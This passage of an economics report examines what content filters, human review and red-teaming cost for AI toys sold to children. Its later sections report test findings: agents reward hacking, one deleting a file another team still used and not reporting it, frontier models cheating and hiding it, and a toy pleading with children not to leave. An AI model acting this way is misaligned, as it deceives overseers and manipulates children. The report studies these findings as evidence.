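The price of AI in the cloud is falling faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

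Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a second, and another study that put the yearly fall at 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. The slower rate is the better fit for toys and their filters, because simple chat and text screening are old abilities by now. Even that rate is a rough guide, since the tests covered mathematics and chess but not judgments such as whether a bedtime story is too frightening.

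If token prices fall 4.7-fold a year, the Shenzhen company that sets aside 18 to 30 yuan for three years of tokens will need only 7.5 to 12.6 yuan, provided it spends 6 to 10 yuan in the first year and moves to cheaper models as they appear. The remaining 10 to 17 yuan would pay for Anthropic's first, expensive kind of filter more than twice over at today's prices. This assumes that children don't start talking to their toys more and that the company doesn't spend the savings on a more capable model.

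Moderation services have not followed this trend. Amazon still charged $0.15 per 1,000 units in May 2026, 17 months after the cut, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. Even at the slower rate, the cost of the underlying computing would have fallen about ninefold in that time. A brand that rents its filter at a fixed price therefore gets none of the saving. To benefit, it would have to run an open classifier itself and replace it every year or so, which takes skills that a small toymaker may lack.

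## What human review costs, and the record of content moderation

Automatic monitoring flags worrying conversations, which somebody has to read. That person's time can cost a toymaker more than the language model does.

### The cost of a reviewer's time

The yearly bill for human review is:

cost = turns per year × share flagged × minutes per case × wage per minute

Suppose a brand has 10,000 toys in use and each handles 30 turns a day, for a total of 300,000. If the filter flags one turn in a thousand, reviewers have to read 300 a day. At a minute each, that takes five hours a day, or 1,825 hours a year, which is about one full-time job. At $10 an hour, the brand pays $18,250 a year, or $1.83 (13 yuan) per toy.

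Baidu's model would handle the same year of talk for about 3.4 yuan, at 1,000 tokens a turn. The 13 yuan for a year of human review is nearly three times the margin on the 99-yuan toy, but only 6 or 7 percent of the margin on the 399-yuan toy. If the child loses interest after two months, review costs about 2 yuan, still almost half the margin on the 99-yuan toy.

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the cost, but the share flagged can vary far more than the others:

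| Share of turns flagged | Cases per day | Cost per toy per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | $18.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | $1.83 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 150 | $0.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | $0.18 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | $0.02 |

Anthropic's newer filter flagged about one request in 2,000. Having people read the 5.5 percent of traffic that its probe passed on would cost $100 per toy per year.

Most flagged turns will be harmless. Suppose one turn in 10,000 is worrying, and the filter catches 90 percent of those but also flags one harmless turn in 1,000. In a million turns, it flags 90 worrying ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then read about twelve cases for each real one, at a cost of about $2. Halving the false alarms would save around 6 yuan per toy per year, so a brand that employs reviewers has good reason to pay for a better filter.

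A reviewer can read one exchange and the few lines before it in a minute. Listening to a full 20-minute chat for every case would raise the bill to $36.50 per toy.

Some cases also need prompt review. If a child tells a toy in the evening that someone is hurting them, a reviewer should see it before the next morning. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year and costs $87,600, or $8.76 per toy for a brand with 10,000 toys in use. A brand needs about 48,000 toys in use to produce enough cases to keep that person busy.

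Reading a random sample is much cheaper. If a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen turns and finds nothing wrong, the brand can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one turn in a thousand is bad. This takes 50 hours and costs $500, which is 5 cents per toy for 10,000 toys. The total is the same for a million toys. Sampling measures how often the toys go wrong, but it will miss nearly all the children who need help.

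### What large platforms spend

Social networks have paid people to review what users write for longer than anyone else, and on a much larger scale. In 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would spend $3.7 billion, or 5 percent of its revenue, on content moderation, according to Liu, Yildirim and Zhang in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (2022). Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users at the time, so this came to roughly $1.50 per user. TikTok spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety, according to *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025). It has more than a billion users, so this is less than $2 per user.

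Both amounts are close to the $1.83 in the toy example, although they also cover software and specialist staff. But Facebook took in around $30 per user that year and could expect to do so again the next, while a toy's buyer pays only once. Five percent of the price of a 99-yuan toy is about 5 yuan, which is more than the seller's unit margin.

Platforms also have few reviewers per user. TikTok reported in a California filing that it had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide at the end of 2023. That is roughly one for every 25,000 users, and not all of these staff review posts. The toy example has one reviewer for every 10,000 users.

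Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how well moderation worked at Twitter shortly before its sale in late 2022. They collected all 375 million public tweets from one day that September. Trained native speakers labelled a representative 540,000 of them, and five months later the team checked which were still online. About 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still up, including some that openly called for mass violence. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but hateful tweets were only about as likely to be gone as neutral ones.

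The team then simulated a system in which software scores every tweet for hatefulness and reach, and people review the tweets starting with the highest scores. The software made too many mistakes to be used without reviewers, but it ranked tweets well enough that half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. Since only 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful, a reviewer reading that top group would still go through about 22 tweets for each hateful one.

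With the number of moderators Twitter reported, such a system would have prevented an average of 24.5 percent of people's exposure to hate across six languages. At a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, preventing 80 percent would have cost 1.3 percent of Twitter's revenue for English tweets alone, or 7.9 percent for all eight languages in the study. Tonneau and colleagues call this feasible because Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of revenue. But Twitter lost $221 million in 2021 on revenue of $5.1 billion, and 7.9 percent of that revenue is about $400 million. The estimate also covers only hate speech.

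### Moderators for each language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year, including how many moderators they have for each official EU language. X (formerly Twitter) had over 2,000 for English in its first report. It had at most two moderators who were native speakers of each of Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024).

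Other platforms have similar gaps. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, compared 2024 and 2025 reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found very limited moderation capacity for smaller languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* adds that smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are widely spoken, but they also get far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content.

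A common template from the European Commission took effect on 1 July 2025 and should have made the platforms' numbers easy to compare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that the first reports to use it, for the second half of 2025, still had many gaps and inconsistencies:

| Platform | Monthly EU users | What it reported about moderators |
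|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 479 million | 6,024 moderators not tied to any language, and no overall total |
| Instagram and Facebook | 289 and 262 million | One shared group, all listed as proficient in English; 4 percent work only in English |
| TikTok | 178 million | Divided by language, with wrong codes for seven languages |
| X | 65 million | More English speakers than its total number of moderators |

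Platforms may also count a person who speaks three languages once under each language, and some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers work on posts from outside Europe. So the reports can show that a language has almost no staff, but they are a poor guide to whether German or French has more.

In the Twitter simulation, reported staffing meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but barely reduced it in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because of the volume of tweets and partly because the software sorted Arabic less well.

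A toymaker that exports has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 10,000 toys in the example speak ten languages, each language produces about half an hour of reading a day, and few people will take a job that short. The brand could use software to translate flagged chats into English for a single reviewer. This costs very little, but a translation may lose the tone of a frightened child, and the filter must first detect the problem in the original language. One of the Shantou toymakers sells to the United Arab Emirates, so its filter may have to detect problems in Arabic.

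### People and AI compared

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with human reviewers on cost and accuracy. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that checks videos so that advertisers can avoid appearing next to unsuitable ones. Professional reviewers judged up to the first minute of each of 1,500 videos, which came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and were in a dozen languages. Six AI models with no special training for the task answered yes-or-no questions about the same material.

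| Reviewer | Alarms that were right | Unsuitable videos found | Combined score (F1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 0.88 | $25 |

Human reviewers cost 65 cents per video, while Flash-Lite, the cheaper Gemini model, cost about 2 cents. At 65 cents per case, review in the toy example would cost $7 per toy per year instead of $1.83. The gap between people and AI would be wider for a toy, because nearly all the AI's cost was for processing pictures, which a toy's transcripts don't contain. Text and transcripts accounted for only 38 cents of Flash-Lite's $28 cost, though its score fell to 0.86 when it was given only text.

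The two Gemini models found about as many of the unsuitable videos as people did but raised more false alarms, so they are suited to a first pass before human review. If people had checked only the videos that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged, the total cost would have been around $680, a saving of 30 percent. The saving is modest because more than half of these videos were unsuitable. A toy's filter might flag only one exchange in a thousand, which would spare people nearly all of the reading.

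The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because their own judgments were used as the correct answers, and a senior colleague then checked a sample for mistakes. It also provides little evidence about child safety, because "Kids", one of its three categories, covers videos made for children, which an alcohol brand would want to avoid. But some of the AI's mistakes would matter in a toy. All six models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and they generally did worse on languages other than English.

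These models are well out of date, and platforms report much better results from newer ones. Meta (2026) announced that in early tests its AI caught twice as many adult sexual solicitations as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Across its policies, Meta's language models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. An insider objected that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the company had too little oversight for such a quick change.

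Tonneau and colleagues got a worse result from GPT-5.1, which caught most hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. The studies may not conflict, because GPT-5.1 had no examples to learn from, while Meta trains its models on its reviewers' past decisions. A toymaker that has never employed reviewers has no such decisions to train on.

Even accurate automation makes many mistakes at TikTok's scale. TikTok's software acted on 93.8 percent of violating content in the EU with no prior human review, and 97.6 percent of those decisions later proved correct, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. With 112 million removals in six months, that leaves about 2.5 million wrong automated decisions.

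### How the source of revenue affects moderation

Cost is only one reason for a company to moderate little. Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of a platform that maximises revenue and has no moderation wages to pay. Even this platform may leave harmful posts up.

Each user in the model has a level of extremeness *x* between 0 and 1 and writes posts to match. People like reading posts up to their own level and dislike anything beyond it, more so the more extreme it is. If the platform removes everything above a cut-off *c*, it loses the people who wrote those posts, and each remaining user gets:

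benefit = v + αx − (c² − x²)/2 − fee

Here *v* is the pleasure of reading and *α* measures the pleasure of posting. A person joins if the benefit is at least zero.

With *v* = 0.32 and, for simplicity, *α* = 0, only people above 0.6 can bear a platform that has no fee and no moderation, so it has 40 percent of the public. If it removes everything above 0.8, even the mildest person stays and it has 80 percent. A platform funded by advertising earns more with more users, so it sets its limit at 0.8. A subscription platform's revenue also depends on how much each person will pay. That revenue is *c* × (0.32 − *c*²/2), which is highest when *c* is about 0.46. The subscription platform therefore removes more than half of all posts and charges a smaller, calmer public.

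In the full model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate content than one funded by subscriptions, but the subscription platform is stricter when it does moderate. Better moderation technology always helps the subscription platform but can hurt the advertising platform by shrinking its user base, so the advertising platform has less reason to improve its filters.

Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, study a platform whose unsafe content puts advertisers' reputations at risk. They find that the platform tends to moderate less than is best for society when users and advertisers both favour unsafe content, and more than is best when their preferences conflict.

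Neither model describes a device sold once, but their incentives suggest how its seller will behave. After the sale, a well-moderated conversation brings in no advertising revenue or fee. Moderation pays only if it attracts buyers or prevents returns, and a parent in a shop can't see whether anyone reviews flagged chats. The seller is therefore likely to spend on preventing problems that customers notice, such as a toy swearing in its first week, and neglect slow harms that appear months later. A toy with a monthly fee is closer to the subscription platform, since a parent who hears something alarming can cancel.

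Strict filters ought to be an easier choice for a toymaker than for Facebook, as long as they don't make the toy dull. A social network that removes extreme posts loses the people who enjoy writing them, but few parents would return a toy because it refused to discuss knives.

### Cuts at very profitable companies

Meta is replacing its human reviewers even though it made a profit of $62 billion in 2024, about seventeen times the moderation budget Zuckerberg announced in 2019. This suggests that thin margins are not the main reason companies cut human review.

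In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside moderation firms, which have included the consulting company Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By mid-2026, language models were handling half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) attributes these figures to the *Financial Times*, whose sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI.

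Meta denies that cost is the motive. It says the new systems are more accurate and work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It says they also spare people from repeatedly viewing graphic material. People will still decide the most serious cases, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

Some of the change came from policy decisions rather than technology. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta told European regulators it had reversed what it regarded as excessive enforcement in late 2024, and that in early 2025 it changed its rules to allow more derogatory language. Looser rules reduce the amount of content a company has to review, regardless of what reviewers cost.

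TikTok is making similar cuts. It announced that it would dismiss hundreds of moderators as it moved to AI, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. In November 2026 dismissed workers were fighting back, as Elton reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The full extent of the cuts is hard to measure because TikTok's California filing for late 2025 gives only "thousands" of trust and safety staff instead of the earlier figure of 40,000, which could mean a large cut or none. Spending may not have fallen, since TikTok still cited $2 billion a year in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *TikTok Invests 2.8 Trillion Won Annually in Trust and Safety* (2025).

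So a company may cut human review even when its margins aren't thin. Meta could afford its old system many times over, but it still weighs spending on reviewers against other uses for the money, which in 2026 include building AI data centres. A toy brand that keeps $28 on a 399-yuan toy could make the same calculation, because being able to afford review doesn't give it any particular reason to buy it.

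These cuts are weaker evidence about safety itself. If Meta's test results hold up in daily use, the company is getting better moderation for less money. A toymaker without reviewers has nobody to check whether its filter works or to handle the cases that Meta still gives to people. The record of rich platforms also doesn't rule out that thin margins make matters worse, because Meta could afford the human review it cut and the seller of a 99-yuan toy can't.

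### A toy's conversations are private

A moderator who removes a popular post early protects everyone who would have seen it. Tonneau and colleagues relied on this when they put widely shared tweets at the top of the reviewers' list. Only one family hears what a toy says, so a minute of a reviewer's time protects far fewer people, and there are no widely shared conversations to review first. The child has also already heard the reply by the time a reviewer reads it. Review can still help other children if the brand uses what it learns to correct every toy, so a brand that can't afford to review every flagged case still has reason to review a sample.

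Social networks also get free help from users who report bad posts. A five-year-old won't report a toy, and parents are often out of the room, so the filter has to find nearly everything by itself, and whatever it misses probably goes unreported.

Most of the record above concerns posts that people chose to publish, whereas a child talking to a plush rabbit may be telling it privately about a parent's illness or a fight at home. In the United States, a company generally needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. China requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. A brand that wants strangers to read these conversations has to explain this to parents, some of whom will refuse or buy a different toy.

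Privacy rules can also raise the wage in the formula. Large platforms keep review cheap by sending much of it to contractors in low-wage countries. Laws on moving personal data abroad make it harder to do this with children's conversations. A brand that has to hire reviewers at $20 an hour would pay $3.65 per toy per year.

Parents are the cheapest reviewers, because a toymaker can send flagged chats to an app on their phones for almost nothing, without involving strangers. For most flagged chats, such as a question about matches, a parent is probably a better reviewer than a contractor because the parent knows the child. Parental review fails when the child is telling the toy about something the parent has done. Someone outside the family would have to read those chats, and because they are rare, most of the cost would be keeping a trained person available.

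## Who pays for red-teaming

Filters and reviewers cost more the more children talk to their toys. Red-teaming is a fixed cost that the brand has to pay before the first sale, when it doesn't know how many toys it will be able to spread the cost across.

### What a round of testing involves

A round of red-teaming starts with a list of failures that would matter in this toy, such as explaining how to light a match, talking about sex, asking a child to keep a secret or pleading with the child not to leave. The testers then write attacks, some of which are blunt questions, while others hide the request in a pretend game or build up to it over twenty minutes. Testers need to speak to the finished toy as well as type to its model, because speech recognition can get a five-year-old's words wrong and give the model a different question.

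Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If it works with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* tries is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives a realistic value for *p*. In a contest the company ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 AI models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, five tries have a 13 percent chance of exposing a weakness, and a hundred tries have a 94 percent chance.

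The brand then rewrites its instructions or adjusts its filters, and the testers repeat the attacks that worked. They also ask harmless questions, such as ones about birthday candles, to check that the toy still answers them.

### The cost per toy

Four testers who work for three weeks at $125 an hour cost $60,000. The cost per toy is the total divided by the number of toys sold:

| Toys sold | One round | One round and two half-price retests |
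|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $12.00 | $24.00 |
| 10,000 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| 100,000 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 300,000 | $0.20 | $0.40 |

The seller of a 99-yuan toy keeps about $0.64 on each one, so it would have to sell nearly 94,000 toys to cover one round of red-teaming. If it sells 300,000, the round takes 31 percent of its total margin. For a brand that keeps $28 on a 399-yuan toy but sells only 5,000, the round takes 43 percent. Red-teaming can therefore take a larger share of a small brand's margin than a large brand's, even when the small brand earns much more per toy.

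The $60,000 is an assumption. Testing firms usually quote a price for each job privately, so there is little public evidence of what they charge. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes across 19 public contests, or about $53,000 per contest, but the similarity to $60,000 is a coincidence. The prizes don't include the company's own staff and computing, and each contest tests many models at once. Divided among all 147 models tested, the prize money comes to about $7,000 per model. Prizes also understate the work involved, since nearly three quarters of the people in the November contest never broke a model and probably earned nothing. A proper test of one toy could cost several times more or less than $60,000.

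A brand can also run a much smaller test itself. Having two employees spend a week trying to make the toy misbehave costs $1,600 at $20 an hour, or 32 cents a toy over 5,000 toys. That is half the margin on the cheapest toy but only about 1 percent of the $28 margin on the 399-yuan one, so cost is no reason for the more expensive toy's brand to skip the test. The two employees would miss subtle attacks, but they would probably notice if the toy explained how to use matches when asked.

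The delay may discourage brands from testing as much as the price does. The module maker Lierda says a new toy can reach mass production in fifteen days, and a three-week test would at least double that time. A brand trying to get its toys into shops before a holiday could lose more from the delay than it would pay the testers.

### Paying again when the model changes

A test applies to one combination of model, instructions and filters. If the brand replaces the model, the old instructions may work less well, and attacks that used to fail may succeed.

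Brands have good reasons to change models. Prices fall quickly, developers retire old versions, and a developer can cut off a brand's access, as OpenAI did to the toymaker FoloToy in November 2025. Over a three-year support period with one change a year, two retests at half price would double the testing bill from $60,000 to $120,000.

For a small brand, a retest can cost more than the new model saves. The Shenzhen company that uses ByteDance's Doubao model has 10,000 toys and spends 6 to 10 yuan a year on tokens for each. If token prices fall 4.7-fold in a year, switching to a cheaper model saves it 4.7 to 7.9 yuan per toy, or about $6,700 to $11,200 a year for all 10,000. A $30,000 retest would use up roughly three to four years of that saving. It would be cheaper for the company to keep the old model, or to switch without a retest. With 300,000 toys, it would save $200,000 to $340,000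 in the first year, and the retest would be a minor expense.

Automation can make retests much cheaper. One language model plays the child and sends the old attacks to the toy's new model, and another judges the replies. A run of 3,000 exchanges at 1,000 tokens each would cost less than 2 yuan on Baidu's role-playing model. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge would add about $9 if it had to read all the same text. Most of the cost of red-teaming comes from inventing attacks and deciding what counts as a failure, and the brand already paid for that in the first round. However, the old attacks can't reveal weaknesses that only the new model has, so someone still has to look for those.

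### One test for every customer

The natural way to avoid these costs is for the model's supplier to test it once for all its customers. Suppose 100 brands each sell 5,000 toys built on the same model. If every brand pays for its own round, testing costs $6 million in total, or $12 a toy. If the supplier spends $600,000 on a single test ten times as large as one brand's round, testing costs $1.20 a toy. Spread over 5 million toys, the same test would cost 12 cents a toy.

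The supplier can also do the work better. It can hire specialists whom a toy brand with ten employees could never keep busy. It can retrain the model or attach a probe to it, which a brand that rents the model can't do. It handles conversations from every toy that uses its model, so it can find a failure in one toy and correct it in all. Baidu's licence already comes with links to services for children's content. For a toy built around a ready-made module, the supplier's tests are probably the only ones it will get.

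But the toy brand adds a character, a memory and a voice to the model, and each can cause failures that don't appear when a tester types questions to the bare model. In a study of children under five, Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre of the University of Cambridge found that AI toys can misunderstand children, do badly at pretend play and react inappropriately to their emotions, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). A test for violent or sexual content would miss these problems. US Senator Marsha Blackburn took a Miko robot to a Senate hearing and complained that it told children "I'm your best friend" and "please don't go!", as Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports. A model can pass every test for dangerous instructions and still say those things if it is given the character of an affectionate friend.

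The supplier could therefore test the model for conversations with children, and each brand could run a shorter test of its own character. Even the short test is hard to afford for brands that sell the cheapest toys. A brand that sells 5,000 of these toys earns a total margin of $3,200, and 160 hours of testing at $20 an hour would use all of it. Testing would cost less if the supplier tested a dozen stock characters and let small brands choose among them. Many sellers already share stock models and voices, so they would lose little variety.

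The supplier has little financial reason to test each brand's toy separately. At 6 to 10 yuan per toy per year, the Shenzhen company with 10,000 toys pays its model supplier $8,500 to $14,200 a year. One $60,000 round of testing would use up four to seven years of those payments, before subtracting the cost of running the model. The supplier's own margin on small toy brands is therefore thin, and only a single test covering all of them is likely to pay for itself.

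### Adult models in children's toys

A supplier can't test on toymakers' behalf until it knows which of its customers make toys. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, investigated this in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, which R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published on 2 March 2026. It found over 20 toys that used OpenAI's models, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The makers of at least five more products claimed to use Google's Gemini, Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

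Cross and Erlich also applied for access as customers, under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address, a credit card number and agreement to their terms. Only Anthropic asked how they planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. Cross and Erlich then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

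A chatbot built in 15 minutes may still be safe if the model's developer has trained the model well. But nobody has yet tested the combination of model and character, and four of the five developers hadn't asked any questions that would have shown them a test was needed.

The developers are more cautious with their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't allow children under 13 to use them, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. In a letter about AI toys, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) cited OpenAI's advice that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and may produce inappropriate output. It also noted that an Amazon search for AI toys returned over 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999.

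The rules for companies that build products on the models are different and vary by developer. Google forbids the use of Gemini in products for people under 18, but da Costa says that Miko's robots and BubblePal, a talking device for stuffed animals, use it. The ban gives Google little reason to test Gemini for use in toys, so a brand that ignores the ban may be using a model that nobody has tested for that purpose. OpenAI allows toymakers to use its models but forbids any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises minors. It has said toymakers are responsible for keeping children away from unsuitable content.

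OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. This fairly answers part of the criticism, because a company can give customers easy access and still monitor how they use it. But OpenAI acted against FoloToy only after PIRG had reported the toy's unsafe answers, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Landymore reports that FoloToy was later still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said the company's access remained blocked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened another account or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

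There is a case for making the brand responsible, since it knows the child's likely age, writes the character and earns far more from each toy than the developer does. Cross objects that AI companies which haven't released a child-safe version of their own chatbots shouldn't let anyone with a credit card build one. She says they are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". Her objection is strongest for the cheapest toys, because a brand with 64 cents per toy can't pay for expert testing, and nobody will do it if the developer doesn't.

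Basic vetting would cost the developer very little. If an employee earning $50 an hour spent ten hours checking each new toy brand, the check would cost $500, or 5 cents a toy for a brand with 10,000 toys. Asking on the sign-up form whether a product is for children would cost almost nothing. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who planned to make a product for children. Applicants could lie, but the list would show how many toys the cost of a test could be spread across.

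Parents can't easily find out who tested a toy. In a letter to toy companies, Fairplay (2026), an American group that campaigns on children's media and marketing, complained that companies reveal too little about which models they use, how they tested their products and what guardrails they added. A brand that pays for thorough testing may therefore struggle to show buyers how its toy differs from an untested one.

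### Whether cheaper models get the same safety work

Even a developer that tests carefully may not test all its models equally. Toymakers tend to buy the cheap ones, so a gap in testing between cheap and expensive models would affect them most.

Developers describe their safety tests in documents, often called system cards, that they publish with new models. These focus partly on dangers that grow with a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that might act against their developers' intentions. A weak model poses less of a threat in most of these areas, so a developer can reasonably test it less closely for them. But a weak model can frighten a child as easily as a strong one. Google can test for this kind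 of harm outside the framework, but a brand can't assume that a model is suitable for a toy because it has a good report on weapons.

Gray Swan's tests allow a comparison between models. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

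| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Flash is Google's cheaper line of models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. This could mean that Google spends less on making its cheap models behave. But Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to an older generation, so Google may have learned how to reduce cheating before it trained Gemini 4. The cheating rates of the two Gemini 4 models also differ by more than a factor of two.

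Differences in ability also complicate the comparison. To cheat, a model has to notice a loophole and know how to use it, so a weak model may simply fail where a stronger one cheats. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a strong model at a low price. In Google's own results, which the AI software company Vellum reproduces, it scored 73.7 percent on a test of long programming tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 74.0 percent, and came first on a test of command-line work. Developers often build such skills with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the desired result and can also teach it to cheat. Flash's high cheating rate may therefore come from how Google trained it for programming, regardless of how much Google spent on safety.

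A fairer comparison would use two models from the same developer and generation that differ mainly in price. The closest pair in the table is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which have nearly the same cheating rates. Sol was somewhat easier to break in Gray Swan's tests of weapons safeguards. Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 2.3 percent of attempts against Sol and 1.4 percent against Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 3.3 percent for Sol and 2.9 percent for Astra. So a developer can give a cheaper model nearly the same protection, but this is only one pair, and Sol is still far more advanced than a cheap toy needs.

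A high price doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five of the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when the testers asked.

Open models may be a bigger concern for toys. Those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, InternetUA reports. In Gray Swan's November contest, attackers broke Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 11.4 percent of attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Toymakers in Shantou already use open models for simple toys. When a brand or platform runs an open model itself, the developer can't see the conversations or cut off access, so the brand or platform has to do all the monitoring and any further testing.

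Cheating on office tasks is also a poor guide to how a model talks to a child. Gray Swan's tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and dark patterns (tricks that steer people against their own interests) are closer to what could go wrong in a toy. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent on sycophancy and 30.7 percent on dark patterns, where lower is better. None of the tracker's nine risk areas is specific to children. A developer could test for such risks by giving its cheap and expensive models the same toy character and the same 3,000 children's questions. One person could read each model's replies in about 50 hours.

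## When a thin margin leads a seller to cut safety

A thin margin alone doesn't mean that a seller will cut safety. The 4G module in a 99-yuan toy costs about 13 yuan, nearly three times what the seller keeps, but no seller leaves it out, because without it the toy wouldn't talk and parents would return it. Since every seller buys the module, the toy's price covers it, and the price could cover a safety filter in the same way.

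### Costs that every seller pays

When a cost rises for all sellers at once, buyers end up paying a share of it that depends on how strongly each side reacts to the price:

share passed on = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity sellers offer changes when the price changes by 1 percent, and demand elasticity is the same measure for the quantity buyers want. Ready-made parts let sellers enter the toy market within weeks, and sellers can leave just as fast, so the supply elasticity is probably high. If it is 8 and the demand elasticity is 2, buyers pay 80 percent of the new cost. Thin margins raise this share, because a seller who keeps 4.5 yuan can't absorb much of the cost and has to raise the price or quit.

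Suppose every seller of a 99-yuan toy had to add a 2-yuan children's filter. The marketplace takes a tenth of the price, so sellers would have to charge about 2.2 yuan more to recover the cost. At a demand elasticity of 2, they would sell about 4 percent fewer toys but still keep 4.5 yuan on each. A year of human review at 13 yuan per toy would raise the price to about 113 yuan and cut sales by around a quarter.

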